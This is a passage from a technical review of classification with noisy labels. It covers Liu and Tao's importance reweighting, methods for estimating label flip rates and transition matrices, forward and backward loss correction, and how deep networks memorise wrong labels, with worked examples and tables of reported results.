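| Reweighting, estimated rates | 76.29 | 73.13 | 75.72 | 76.24 |
| Reweighting, cross-validated rates | 76.48 | 73.23 | 76.81 | 76.43 |

Liu and Tao left out the corrected hinge loss because it isn't convex. The kernel hinge comparison also included an earlier noise-tolerant method that combines ten kernels and averaged 68.19%.

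Reweighting with cross-validated rates has the highest average in every column, 1.4 to 1.8 points above no correction. On individual datasets, gains of this size are well within the variation between splits. With the kernel hinge loss, its standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 8.1 points.

Averaging over 18 combinations makes the comparison more precise. If the results were independent, the difference between two averages in the table would have a standard error of about half a point. The true uncertainty is larger because the splits reuse the same few hundred examples. The improvement over no correction may well be real, but the lead over the best competing method is only 0.2 to 1.0 points, too small to establish that reweighting is better.

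The kernel hinge gain also comes mostly from one dataset. On the breast cancer data, reweighting with cross-validated rates raised average accuracy from 63.1% to 70.9%, which is about the accuracy of always predicting negative. On the other five datasets together, it gained less than 0.2 points.

### Where the gains came from

Unequal flip rates move the threshold of an uncorrected classifier, so the correction should help most at (0.3, 0.1), but the version with estimated rates does not follow this pattern. The next table gives its gain over no correction, in percentage points, averaged over the six datasets.

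| Flip rates | Kernel, hinge | Kernel, logistic | Linear, hinge | Linear, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | +2.6 | +4.7 | +1.9 | +3.2 |

Nearly all the benefit came with 40% symmetric noise. This supports Liu and Tao's claim that reweighting can help with symmetric noise, for which the correct label-dependent costs are equal. But with unequal flip rates, the method improved accuracy by at most half a point.

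The version with estimated rates also had lower accuracy than label-dependent costs with the linear hinge loss (75.72% versus 76.06%). It fell furthest behind on the image data, where its accuracy was within half a point of the uncorrected classifier's at every noise setting. The estimated flip rates may have been close to zero, which would make all the weights close to 1.

Cross-validation did much better on the image data, but this may not be because it found the right flip rates. With 40% symmetric noise, label-dependent costs raised the linear hinge classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 81.8%. The correct costs would have been equal and changed nothing, so cross-validation must have picked unequal costs that happened to suit this dataset. Some of the advantage of reweighting with cross-validated rates could likewise come from having extra settings to tune.

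### A test with the true flip rates

In *Learning with Confident Examples*, Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017) gave several methods the true flip rates and tested them on tasks such as deciding whether an image shows a particular digit. With logistic regression on the MNIST digits, Liu and Tao's weights gave average F1 scores between 0 and 0.16, while label-dependent costs gave scores between 0.64 and 0.87.

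The weighted classifiers often predicted the same class for every image. If a tenth of the images are positive, always predicting positive gives an F1 score of 0.18, and always predicting negative gives 0. With a neural network, reweighting averaged 0.182 on MNIST in three of the four noise settings, the score for always predicting positive. In the fourth, where no positive images were mislabeled as negative, it scored 0.984, about as high as the other methods.

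Northcutt and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the estimated posterior. They calculated the weights from a classifier's predicted probabilities, an approach that Liu and Tao had found performed badly and had replaced with density ratios. The test therefore shows that correct flip rates aren't enough when the posterior is poor, but not that Liu and Tao's density-ratio version fails. Negative weights could explain why the failures were so severe.

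Northcutt and colleagues propose Rank Pruning, which avoids dividing by an estimated probability. It uses the flip rates to work out how many labels in each class are wrong, removes that many of the least plausible ones, and gives the rest a weight of 1/(1 − ρ₊₁) or 1/(1 − ρ₋₁), depending on the class. When the classes don't overlap, these are exactly the ideal importance weights. Only the ranking of the examples has to be right. Its F1 scores on the same MNIST tasks were between 0.62 and 0.89.

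Other methods learn the weights instead of calculating them. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) cites Meta-Weight-Net, which uses a set of examples with clean labels to train a small neural network that produces the weights.

### Is a second classifier necessary?

A learner that has the noisy posterior and the flip rates can classify without training another classifier. It can calculate the clean posterior and predict +1 when this exceeds 1/2, which in the example means moving the threshold on the noisy posterior to 0.4. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) uses this "plug-in" rule with nearest-neighbour estimates, and *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) studied the same general approach. Reweighting instead uses the noisy posterior and the flip rates to train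 another classifier.

The plug-in rule is also less sensitive to errors in the posterior, because its prediction depends only on which side of 0.4 the estimate falls. An estimate of 0.12 instead of 0.10 doesn't change the prediction, but it gives a label that is certainly wrong a weight of 0.28.

Zhang, Lee and Agarwal (2021), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process*, extend the plug-in rule to many classes and prove that its excess risk is at most a constant times the average error of the estimated noisy posterior. For two classes, a direct calculation shows that the excess risk is at most 2/(1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁) times that error. At the flip rates in the example, an average error of 0.03 puts accuracy at most 10 points below the best possible.

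When the estimate comes from minimising the logistic loss, their bound is proportional to the square root of the excess logistic risk on the noisy labels. If that excess shrinks as 1/√n, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), the same rate as in Liu and Tao's Proposition 2. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect a second classifier to learn faster.

If the learner knew the noisy posterior exactly, it wouldn't even need the recorded labels to train one. For each input, it could minimise

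P(Y=+1|x)·ℓ(f(x), +1) + P(Y=−1|x)·ℓ(f(x), −1)

which is what the weighted loss equals on average over the observed labels at that input.

A second classifier is most useful when the final model has to be simpler than the one that estimates the posterior. For example, a bank might want a linear rule that its staff can inspect, or a filter might have to run on a cheap device. The plug-in rule gives a classifier as complicated as the posterior estimate, whereas reweighting finds the classifier in the simpler family with the lowest clean risk for the chosen loss. The second classifier might also smooth out random errors in the posterior estimate, although it can learn systematic ones.

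Liu and Tao didn't compare reweighting with the plug-in rule, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures what the second training step added. Zhang and colleagues compared the rule with two methods that correct the training loss, the first of which is the many-class version of the corrected loss. The second, forward correction, multiplies the predicted clean posterior by the transition matrix before comparing it with the recorded label, much as Bootkrajang and Kabán do in their flip model. The table shows test accuracy in per cent when 45% of the labels in certain classes change to a similar class and the learner knows the transition matrix.

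| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Plug-in rule | 87.6 | 82.7 |
| Corrected loss | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Forward correction | 84.5 | 85.7 |

The plug-in rule came second on both datasets and was much better than no correction. Forward correction beat it by three points on CIFAR-10, so changing the training process can still be worthwhile. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) notes that, in theory, correcting its training objective gives the same network as training on clean labels, whereas correcting only the predictions leaves a network that has learned the noisy posterior. Zhang and colleagues warn that this posterior can be hard to estimate, particularly with neural networks, whose predicted probabilities are often inaccurate.

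## Estimating the flip rates from noisy data alone

Label-dependent costs, the corrected loss and importance reweighting all use the flip rates, but noisy labels alone don't determine them. Suppose the noisy posterior P(Ŷ=+1|x) ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 over the inputs. The table gives three explanations that fit equally well.

| ρ₊₁ | ρ₋₁ | Range of the clean posterior | Correct threshold on the noisy posterior |
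|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.87 | 0.425 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, every label is correct and the classes overlap heavily, while in the last row, label noise causes much of the apparent overlap. All three rows produce the same distribution of inputs and observed labels, so a learner can't distinguish them by collecting more data, even though they require different classifiers. This distribution is consistent with any ρ₊₁ from 0 to 0.3 combined with any ρ₋₁ from 0 to 0.1. The learner needs an assumption about the clean data to choose among these rates.

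### The lowest noisy posterior

Liu and Tao choose the largest rates that fit. Their Theorem 4 starts from the identity

P(Ŷ=+1|x) = (1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁)·P(Y=+1|x) + ρ₋₁

The flip rates sum to less than 1, so the first term is never negative and the noisy posterior P(Ŷ=1|x) is at least ρ₋₁ at every input. By the same argument, P(Ŷ=−1|x) is at least ρ₊₁.

Now suppose that some input is certainly negative. Its clean posterior is 0, the first term disappears, and its noisy posterior equals ρ₋₁ exactly. Likewise, at an input that is certainly positive, P(Ŷ=−1|x) equals ρ₊₁. Inputs that belong to one class with certainty are called anchor points. If each class has at least one, then

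**ρ₋₁ = min P(Ŷ=+1|x) and ρ₊₁ = min P(Ŷ=−1|x)**

where each minimum runs over all inputs. The learner doesn't have to know in advance which inputs are anchor points. It estimates the noisy posterior at every training input and takes the lowest value for each label.

Liu and Tao consider the assumption mild, because an input far from the decision boundary probably belongs to one class with near certainty. This is plausible for spam but less so for predicting which patients will fall ill within five years, since hardly anyone's outcome is certain. If the clean posterior only ranges from 0.05 to 0.9 and the true rates are 0.3 and 0.1, the minimum gives estimates of 0.36 and 0.13, even with unlimited data.

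### Three ways to estimate the noisy posterior

Liu and Tao considered three estimators of the noisy posterior.

- A probabilistic classifier, such as logistic regression, trained on the noisy labels. Liu and Tao left out its poor results.
- Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps up to estimate how common an input is. Bayes' rule then gives P(ŷ|x) = P(x|ŷ)·P(ŷ)/P(x). This converges to the right answer but needs a lot of data when there are many features.
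- Density ratio estimation, which fits the ratio P(x|ŷ)/P(x) directly instead of estimating two densities and dividing them. Liu and Tao used a method called KLIEP, which still requires the user to choose a kernel width.

They attribute the probabilistic classifier's failure to its fixed form. Label noise makes this problem worse for logistic regression. With flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the true noisy posterior levels off at 0.1 and 0.7, but a logistic curve continues towards 0 and 1. The fit is therefore likely to be worst at the extremes, which is where the method takes its minimum. Northcutt and colleagues object in their rank pruning paper that the lowest predicted probability is often 0.

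### Scott's mixture-proportion view

An earlier approach uses the distribution of inputs in each observed class. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues wanted to distinguish neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector. Pure samples of either are very hard to collect, even in a laboratory, so each training set is a mixture of the two. Clayton Scott, one of the team, later published an efficient algorithm for estimating the proportions in such mixtures.

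The method asks how large a share of the observed positives could have come from the distribution of the observed negatives. This share can't exceed the lowest value of the ratio

P(x|Ŷ=+1) / P(x|Ŷ=−1)

because at the input where the ratio is lowest, a larger share would require more observed positives than there are. Take balanced classes with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1, so that 40% of the observed labels are positive. At an input that is certainly negative, the ratio is (0.1/0.4)/(0.9/0.6) = 1/6. Swapping the classes gives 2/7. Writing a and b for these two numbers, the fraction of positive labels that are wrong is

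π₊₁ = a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) = 0.125

and the matching formula for negative labels gives π₋₁ = 0.25. These are the correct inverse rates.

The result is correct only if the true classes are "mutually irreducible", meaning that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's. This requires the clean posterior to come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, which, as Liu and Tao point out, is essentially the anchor-point assumption.

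Two bell curves with different means satisfy the condition only if their variances are equal. Suppose the classes are equally common, negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positives have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The wider curve has more mass in both tails, so no input is certainly negative. The clean posterior probability of the positive class is lowest at x = −1, where it is about 0.10. If ρ₊₁ = 0.3 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1, both methods would then take ρ₋₁ to be about 0.16.

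Blanchard and colleagues show that the mutually irreducible solution always exists and is unique. Of all the explanations that fit the data, it has the most label noise and the greatest separation between the true classes. They also prove that it is the only solution a rule can choose if the rule

- works for every pair of distinct observed distributions,
- treats the two classes symmetrically,
- responds continuously to changes in the amount of noise, and
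- recovers the same true classes after a little more mixing.

That makes it a sensible default, but it doesn't make real classes irreducible.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a result that no estimator of the mixture proportion has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. But if each class has a region of inputs where the other never occurs, their estimator's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

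### How accurate were the estimates?

Liu and Tao compared the lowest-posterior estimate with Scott's method and with cross-validation on the noisy labels. They used artificial data with 1,000 points and two medical datasets, Heart (270 patients) and Diabetes (768). The true rates (ρ₊₁, ρ₋₁) were (0, 0.4), (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2). The next table gives the average distance between the true rate and the mean estimate over ten random splits.

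| Data | Cross-validation | Scott's method | Lowest posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 0.115 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Artificial, 20 features | 0.238 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Heart | 0.133 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Diabetes | 0.128 | 0.099 | 0.019 |

Scott's method was slightly better on the artificial data, and the lowest-posterior method was better on the medical data. Estimates from single splits were less accurate than these averages. On the Heart dataset with true flip rates of (0.2, 0.2), the lowest-posterior method gave (0.121, 0.131) on average, with standard deviations of about 0.06.

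Liu and Tao gave Scott's method the true class proportions, which they said it needs to produce flip rates. The method doesn't strictly need them, because the inverse rates and the observed label counts determine them.

They offer two reasons for their method's errors. The data may contain no anchor points, and KLIEP may estimate the posterior badly because the kernel width is hard to choose. But a lack of anchor points can only push the estimates up, and five of the six average estimates on Heart were too low, so errors in the estimated posterior are the more likely cause there.

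### The dispute over cross-validation

Natarajan and colleagues tuned the flip rates by cross-validation on noisy labels. Liu and Tao object that this is slow and has no guarantee, and their table supports them. On the two-feature artificial data, cross-validation estimated the flip rates as (0.424, 0.352) when the true rates were (0.2, 0.2).

As with the choice of label-dependent costs, the validation score measures agreement with the noisy labels. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that balanced error is the only measure based on the two classes' error rates that avoids this problem for all flip rates and class proportions. But we can't determine the flip rates even with balanced error, because the explanations in the opening table give identical noisy data.

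Yet when Liu and Tao used cross-validated rates for reweighting, average accuracy was slightly higher than with rates from the lowest posterior. This is partly because badly wrong rates can still give a reasonable threshold, since the threshold depends only on the difference between them. The estimates of (0.424, 0.352) put the threshold at 0.464, close to the correct 0.5. But on Heart with true rates of (0, 0.4), the average cross-validated rates were (0.186, 0.050), which imply a threshold of 0.43 instead of 0.70. A classifier with that threshold would predict positive for any input with more than about a 5% chance of truly being positive.

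### How a minimum goes wrong

Taking the minimum of many estimates tends to select one that is too low by chance. Suppose a dataset has 100 anchor points with a true noisy posterior of 0.2, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest estimate will average about 0.125. With 1,000 anchor points it will average about 0.10, so extra anchor points make the estimate worse unless the individual errors also shrink. In practice, neighbouring inputs have similar errors, which weakens the effect.

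A common remedy is to use a percentile close to the extreme instead of the extreme itself. This reduces the downward bias but can overshoot if fewer inputs than expected are anchor points. Noisy estimates and missing anchor points bias the result in opposite directions, so the two biases may partly cancel.

The average estimates on Heart show how such errors affect the importance weights. The true flip rates are (0.2, 0.2), the estimates are (0.121, 0.131), and the noisy posterior is correct throughout.

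| Input | Recorded label | Correct weight | Weight with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly negative | +1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Certainly negative | −1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Even odds | +1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Even odds | −1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Certainly positive | +1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Certainly positive | −1 | 0 | 0.53 |

Labels that are certainly wrong now keep about half the weight of an ordinary example. This would hardly affect a flexible classifier, because the weights at even odds are almost right and its threshold barely moves. A linear classifier is more vulnerable to wrong labels far from the boundary.

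### Counting confident examples

Rank Pruning estimates the flip rates by counting confidently classified examples instead of taking a minimum. It treats an example as a confident positive if its predicted probability of a positive label is at or above the average for the observed positives. The estimate of ρ₊₁ is the share of these confident positives that have a negative label. Similarly, the estimate of ρ₋₁ is the share of positive labels among examples whose predicted probability is at or below the average for the observed negatives.

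Suppose 500 positives and 500 negatives don't overlap, and the flip rates are 0.3 for positives and 0.1 for negatives. The 400 observed positives consist of 350 true positives, with a noisy posterior of 0.7, and 50 true negatives, with a noisy posterior of 0.1. The average posterior over these 400 examples is 0.625, which is the threshold. All 500 true positives are above it, and 150 of them have a negative label, so the estimated flip rate for positives is exactly 0.3. A true negative could distort the count only if its predicted probability were more than 0.5 too high.

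The count is exact in this ideal case. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the estimates are too high, even with unlimited data, when the classes overlap or the predictions are poor enough. In an illustration with true rates of 0.4 and 0.1, the method gave 0.42 and 0.11. On the MNIST digits with logistic regression, the average error in ρ₊₁ was 0.105 over a wide range of noise levels. The estimate of ρ₊₁ was 0.048 when there was no noise, and 0.379 when no positives were mislabelled but 80% of the observed positives were really negatives.

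Their formula for this bias matched the MNIST estimates to within 0.003 on average, but it requires the true labels, so a user can't apply it to correct the estimates.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) extends the count to many classes. Each class j has a threshold t_j, the average predicted probability of j among examples labeled j. An example with label i counts as a probable member of class j if its predicted probability for j reaches t_j. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts only toward the most probable of those classes. Separate thresholds keep a class whose probability the model overestimates from being assigned too many examples of other classes. The algorithm puts the counts for each pair (i, j) in a table and scales them to match the number of examples with each label, to estimate how often each pair of recorded and true classes occurs. Dividing each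 entry by the total for its true class gives the transition matrix.

Confident learning works with any classifier, provided that the prediction for each example comes from a model that wasn't trained on it. The method assumes class-conditional noise, and the proof that it finds errors exactly requires further conditions on the predictions. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class. It also flagged suspicious labels for the 2021 survey of benchmark errors.

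A recent system called CANOLA takes averages instead of counts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, train a network on examples that are probably clean, because the networks' predictions agree with their labels. They then estimate each entry of the matrix as

T_ij = (sum of P(Y=i|x) over examples labelled j) / (sum of P(Y=i|x) over all examples)

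This estimate is biased when classes overlap, even if the network's probabilities are perfect. Suppose half the inputs have a clean posterior of 0.9 and half have 0.1, with flip rates ρ₊₁ = 0.3 and ρ₋₁ = 0.1. The formula gives ρ₊₁ = 0.41 because it counts part of every true negative as a positive. Bootkrajang and Kabán's update avoids this by also conditioning on the recorded label. Nguyen and colleagues report that their whole framework, which also relabels examples, removed about 25% of the label errors on average, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the estimated matrix is.

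### Transition matrices without clear anchor points

With many classes, the anchor-point method selects the input with the highest noisy posterior for class i and uses that input's noisy posteriors for all classes as row i of the matrix. One bad estimate can therefore make an entire row wrong. Several methods are designed to reduce this sensitivity.

*Dual T* (2020) keeps the anchor points but splits the matrix into two factors, using the class the model predicts as an intermediate class. One factor comes from the model's outputs at the anchor points and the other from counting labels, which is easier than estimating probabilities. T-revision (Xia et al., 2019) starts from inputs that only resemble anchor points, then adjusts the matrix while training the classifier.

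Volume minimisation estimates the transition matrix without searching for anchor points. The noisy posterior at any input is an average of the matrix's rows, weighted by the clean posterior, so with three classes all the noisy posteriors lie inside a triangle whose corners are the three rows. If there are anchor points, their noisy posteriors are exactly at the corners. Without them, many triangles enclose the posteriors, and *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) picks the smallest. It trains the matrix and a classifier together, with one loss term for fitting the noisy labels and another for keeping the triangle (or its equivalent for more classes) small.

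The smallest triangle is the right one if the inputs are "sufficiently scattered", a condition that includes anchor points as a special case. With three classes, it is enough that for every ordered pair of classes, some inputs have an 80% chance of belonging to the first and a 20% chance of belonging to the second, so no input has to belong to a class with certainty. With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the smallest one runs from the lowest noisy posterior to the highest. The method then gains nothing, because it needs the same assumption as Liu and Tao's.

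*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) uses the fact that label noise makes the class probabilities of different inputs more alike. Among the clean posteriors that could explain the noisy labels, it favors the one whose predictions differ most between random pairs of inputs. Blanchard and colleagues similarly choose the solution with the most separation. The method doesn't search for anchor points either, but its theory assumes that the sample contains them.

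### Finding a pure region and counting its labels

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, object that all these methods still depend on accurate posteriors at individual points. In the worst case, the best achievable error at a point shrinks as n^(−α/(2α+d)), where d is the number of features and α measures how smooth the posterior is. With α = 1 and 20 features, halving the error takes about four million times as much data.

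Their alternative works on a region of inputs instead of a point. For each class j, it proceeds as follows:

1. Use half the data to train binary classifiers that separate label j from all other labels.
2. On the other half, find the region where label j is most frequent, subject to a minimum number of examples.
3. Count the labels in that region. Their proportions are the estimated flip rates for class j.

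One version sets a cutoff on a single classifier's score. The other trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for leaving examples out of the region, and chooses among them.

The error bound has two main parts, a sampling error and a bias. The sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples in the region. The bias is proportional to the share of the region that doesn't truly belong to class j plus a term for how far the region is from the best one. With two classes, the constant of proportionality is 2/(1 − ρ₊₁ − ρ₋₁), or 3.3 at flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1. A class without anchor points therefore leaves a bias that more data doesn't remove, though the bias is small if some region is nearly pure. A smaller region is usually purer but has a larger sampling error.

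de Juan and colleagues describe these as the first finite-sample guarantees for estimating the transition matrix. For the cutoff version, the guarantee is too loose to be informative on ordinary datasets. On MNIST, with 35,000 images in the second half, the sampling term at 95% confidence would be about 0.74 even if the region contained all of them. The version with costs has a much better constant, and its sampling term is about 0.22 for a region of 350 images, the minimum they allowed.

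The measured errors were far smaller. The table gives the mean absolute error over all entries of the matrix. The classifiers were neural networks for MNIST, random forests for Letter (26 printed letters) and Satellite (six types of land), and logistic regression on features from a pretrained network for CIFAR-10. "Uniform" noise moves 20% of labels to a random other class, and "flip" noise moves 45% to one particular class. The last column gives the error from assuming that every label is correct, calculated from the definitions of the noise.

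| Data and noise | Anchor points | Cutoff | Costs | No noise assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| MNIST, uniform | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Letter, uniform | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Satellite, uniform | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, flip | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| MNIST, flip | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
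| Letter, flip | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Satellite, flip | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

The improvement is clearest on Letter, where the anchor-point method did worse than assuming no noise. Elsewhere the improvement is smaller, and under flip noise the anchor-point method beat the cutoff version on three of the four datasets and both versions on Satellite. The choice of classifier also matters. With logistic regression on Satellite and uniform noise, all three methods had errors of at least 0.067, no better than assuming no noise.

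These tests used artificial, class-conditional noise, and the tables don't include Dual T, T-revision, volume minimisation or total variation. De Juan and colleagues also warn that the method becomes computationally demanding with many classes, because each class needs its own classifiers, and that it may struggle with rare classes. On Letter, the version with costs had to train 520 classifiers.

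## Deep networks and many classes

Estimates of the transition matrix start from a model of the noisy posterior. A neural network is flexible enough to represent almost any posterior, but with enough training it can also memorize the recorded labels, right or wrong. It then predicts every training label with near certainty, so its probabilities no longer show how often labels flip.

### Memorising wrong labels

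*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that standard image networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly even when every label was a random class, using the same training settings as for the true labels. Their error on new images approached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

Networks usually learn simple patterns that many examples share before they start to memorise, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in plain fully connected networks trained with artificial label noise. The table shows those networks after five epochs (passes through the training data).

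| Flip rate | Training examples whose recorded label the network predicts | Mislabelled examples whose true class it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| 40% | 59.1% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 39.3% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 20.0% | 82.8% |

At that stage the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, then fell. After 200 epochs the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels.

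*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) attributes the early phase to correct labels dominating the overall gradient. Suppose there are ten classes and 60% symmetric noise. Among cat photos, 40% still have the label "cat", while each other label appears on 6.7%. An update that raises the predicted probability of "cat" for cat photos in general lowers the average loss, while the gradients from the wrong labels point in nine different directions and largely cancel. To fit a particular wrong label, the network has to use details specific to the mislabeled photo.

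*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that early learning followed by memorisation occurs even in simple linear models. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives the same two stages for neural networks on a simplified data distribution.

But networks can also fit the noisy labels before the clean ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning modular arithmetic did this, and a three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order. These networks used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, whereas image networks usually train on small batches. Early learning also fails if most cats are labelled "dog", because the simplest pattern in the data is then wrong.

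### Forward and backward correction

A transition matrix can correct this kind of error. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, give two ways to use one when training a network. Take blurry photos of three animals, with these flip rates:

| | Labelled fox | Labelled dog | Labelled cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True fox** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **True dog** | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
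| **True cat** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a photo has clean posteriors of 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Its label is "dog" with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42, "fox" with probability 0.30 and "cat" with probability 0.28. A network that has learned the noisy posterior therefore classifies the photo as a dog.

Forward correction puts this calculation between the network and the loss. If the network gives class i the probability pᵢ, the loss for the recorded label j is

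**forward loss = −log Σᵢ T_ij · pᵢ**

The average loss over the noisy labels is lowest when the network outputs the clean posterior, because multiplying the clean posterior by T gives the noisy posterior. After training, the program uses the network's output without multiplying it by T.

Backward correction is the many-class version of the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. Writing ℓᵢ for the ordinary loss when the label is i,

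**backward loss = Σᵢ (T⁻¹)_ji · ℓᵢ**

Inverting the matrix in the example gives

- 2ℓ(fox) − 0.75ℓ(dog) − 0.25ℓ(cat) for the label "fox";
- 1.25ℓ(dog) − 0.25ℓ(cat) for "dog";
- ℓ(cat) for "cat".

If the network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the losses are:

| Recorded label | Cross-entropy | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.51 | 1.20 | −0.46 |
| Dog | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Cat | 2.30 | 1.27 | 2.30 |

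For a true fox, the backward loss averages 0.5 × (−0.46) + 0.3 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 0.51, which is the clean loss. This equality holds for any network and any loss. The forward guarantee is weaker because it covers only the minimiser and requires both a network that can represent the clean posterior and a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy. However, forward correction needs no matrix inversion and never gives a negative loss.

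In practice, forward correction usually works better. Patrini and colleagues changed 20% or 60% of the labels in certain classes to one similar class and trained residual networks, a standard type of image network. Each figure in the table is the test accuracy, in per cent, from a single run.

| Data and flip rate | No correction | Backward, true T | Forward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, estimated T |
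|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 63.5 | 53.8 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 18.5 | 15.9 |

At a 60% flip rate, most labels in an affected class are wrong, and the network can learn this only from the matrix. With the true matrix, forward correction matched the 68.5% accuracy that cross-entropy reached on clean CIFAR-100 labels. With an estimated matrix, the whole gain disappeared, possibly because CIFAR-100 has few images per class. Even with the true matrix, backward correction did worse than no correction at the lower flip rate. Patrini and colleagues suspect that the matrix inversion or the drastic change to the loss makes training harder.

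They also tested Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photos in 14 categories, with about 38% of the labels wrong. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet, they reached 68.9% accuracy without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The same network trained on 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2%. Forward correction followed by further training on the clean labels gave 80.4%, but they didn't try the same sequence without the correction, so it's unclear how much the correction contributed.

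Neither correction prevents memorisation. In the example, the forward loss for a photo labelled "cat" is still lowest when the network assigns a probability of 1 to "cat".

### Importance weights for many classes

Liu and Tao's weights extend to many classes with the same matrix. The weight for the recorded label j is still the clean posterior divided by the noisy one:

**β(x, j) = [Σᵢ P(Ŷ=i|x) · (T⁻¹)_ij] / P(Ŷ=j|x)**

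For the blurry photo, the weights are 0.6/0.30 = 2 for "fox", 0.3/0.42 = 0.71 for "dog" and 0.1/0.28 = 0.36 for "cat". Out of 100 such photos, the 30 labeled "fox" count as 60, the 42 labeled "dog" count as 30 and the 28 labeled "cat" count as 10.

As with two classes, errors in the estimated posterior can make some weights negative.

### Why the weights can fade

Importance weights work by changing which training errors a classifier makes. A linear classifier has to make some errors when the classes overlap, but a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no trade-off between errors for the weights to change.

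A short calculation shows what happens next. With two classes, the logistic loss at a large margin m is about e^(−m), and

β·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln β))

A weight of β therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln β, so even a weight of 256 shifts it by only 5.5. Once the network fits every label, training keeps lowering the loss by increasing the margins, so a fixed shift matters less and less. For linear classifiers on separable data, theory predicts that gradient descent approaches the separator with the largest margin, which depends on where the points are, not on their weights.

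Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether this also holds for nonlinear networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with relative class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after enough epochs most of them had no visible effect on the share of test images classified as dogs. For each of the 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine random starts. On average, 82% of the 17 resulting classifiers agreed on a test image. Models that differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time.

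The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class. It also happened in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of the importance weights took over 100 epochs to disappear, and such models usually train for three or four. Stopping early therefore preserves much of the effect. So does a penalty on the network's squared weights, which keeps the margins from growing without limit. However, the strength of the penalty determines how much the importance weights matter, and Byrd and Lipton see no principled way to choose it.

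Byrd and Lipton's weights were positive and depended only on the class, whereas Liu and Tao's ideal weight for a label that is certainly wrong is zero. A weight of zero removes the example, so the weight's effect can't fade during training. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class did change the final predictions. But on the Heart data, errors in the estimated flip rates would give certainly wrong labels a weight of about 0.5, and a network that trains for long enough would probably memorise those labels anyway.

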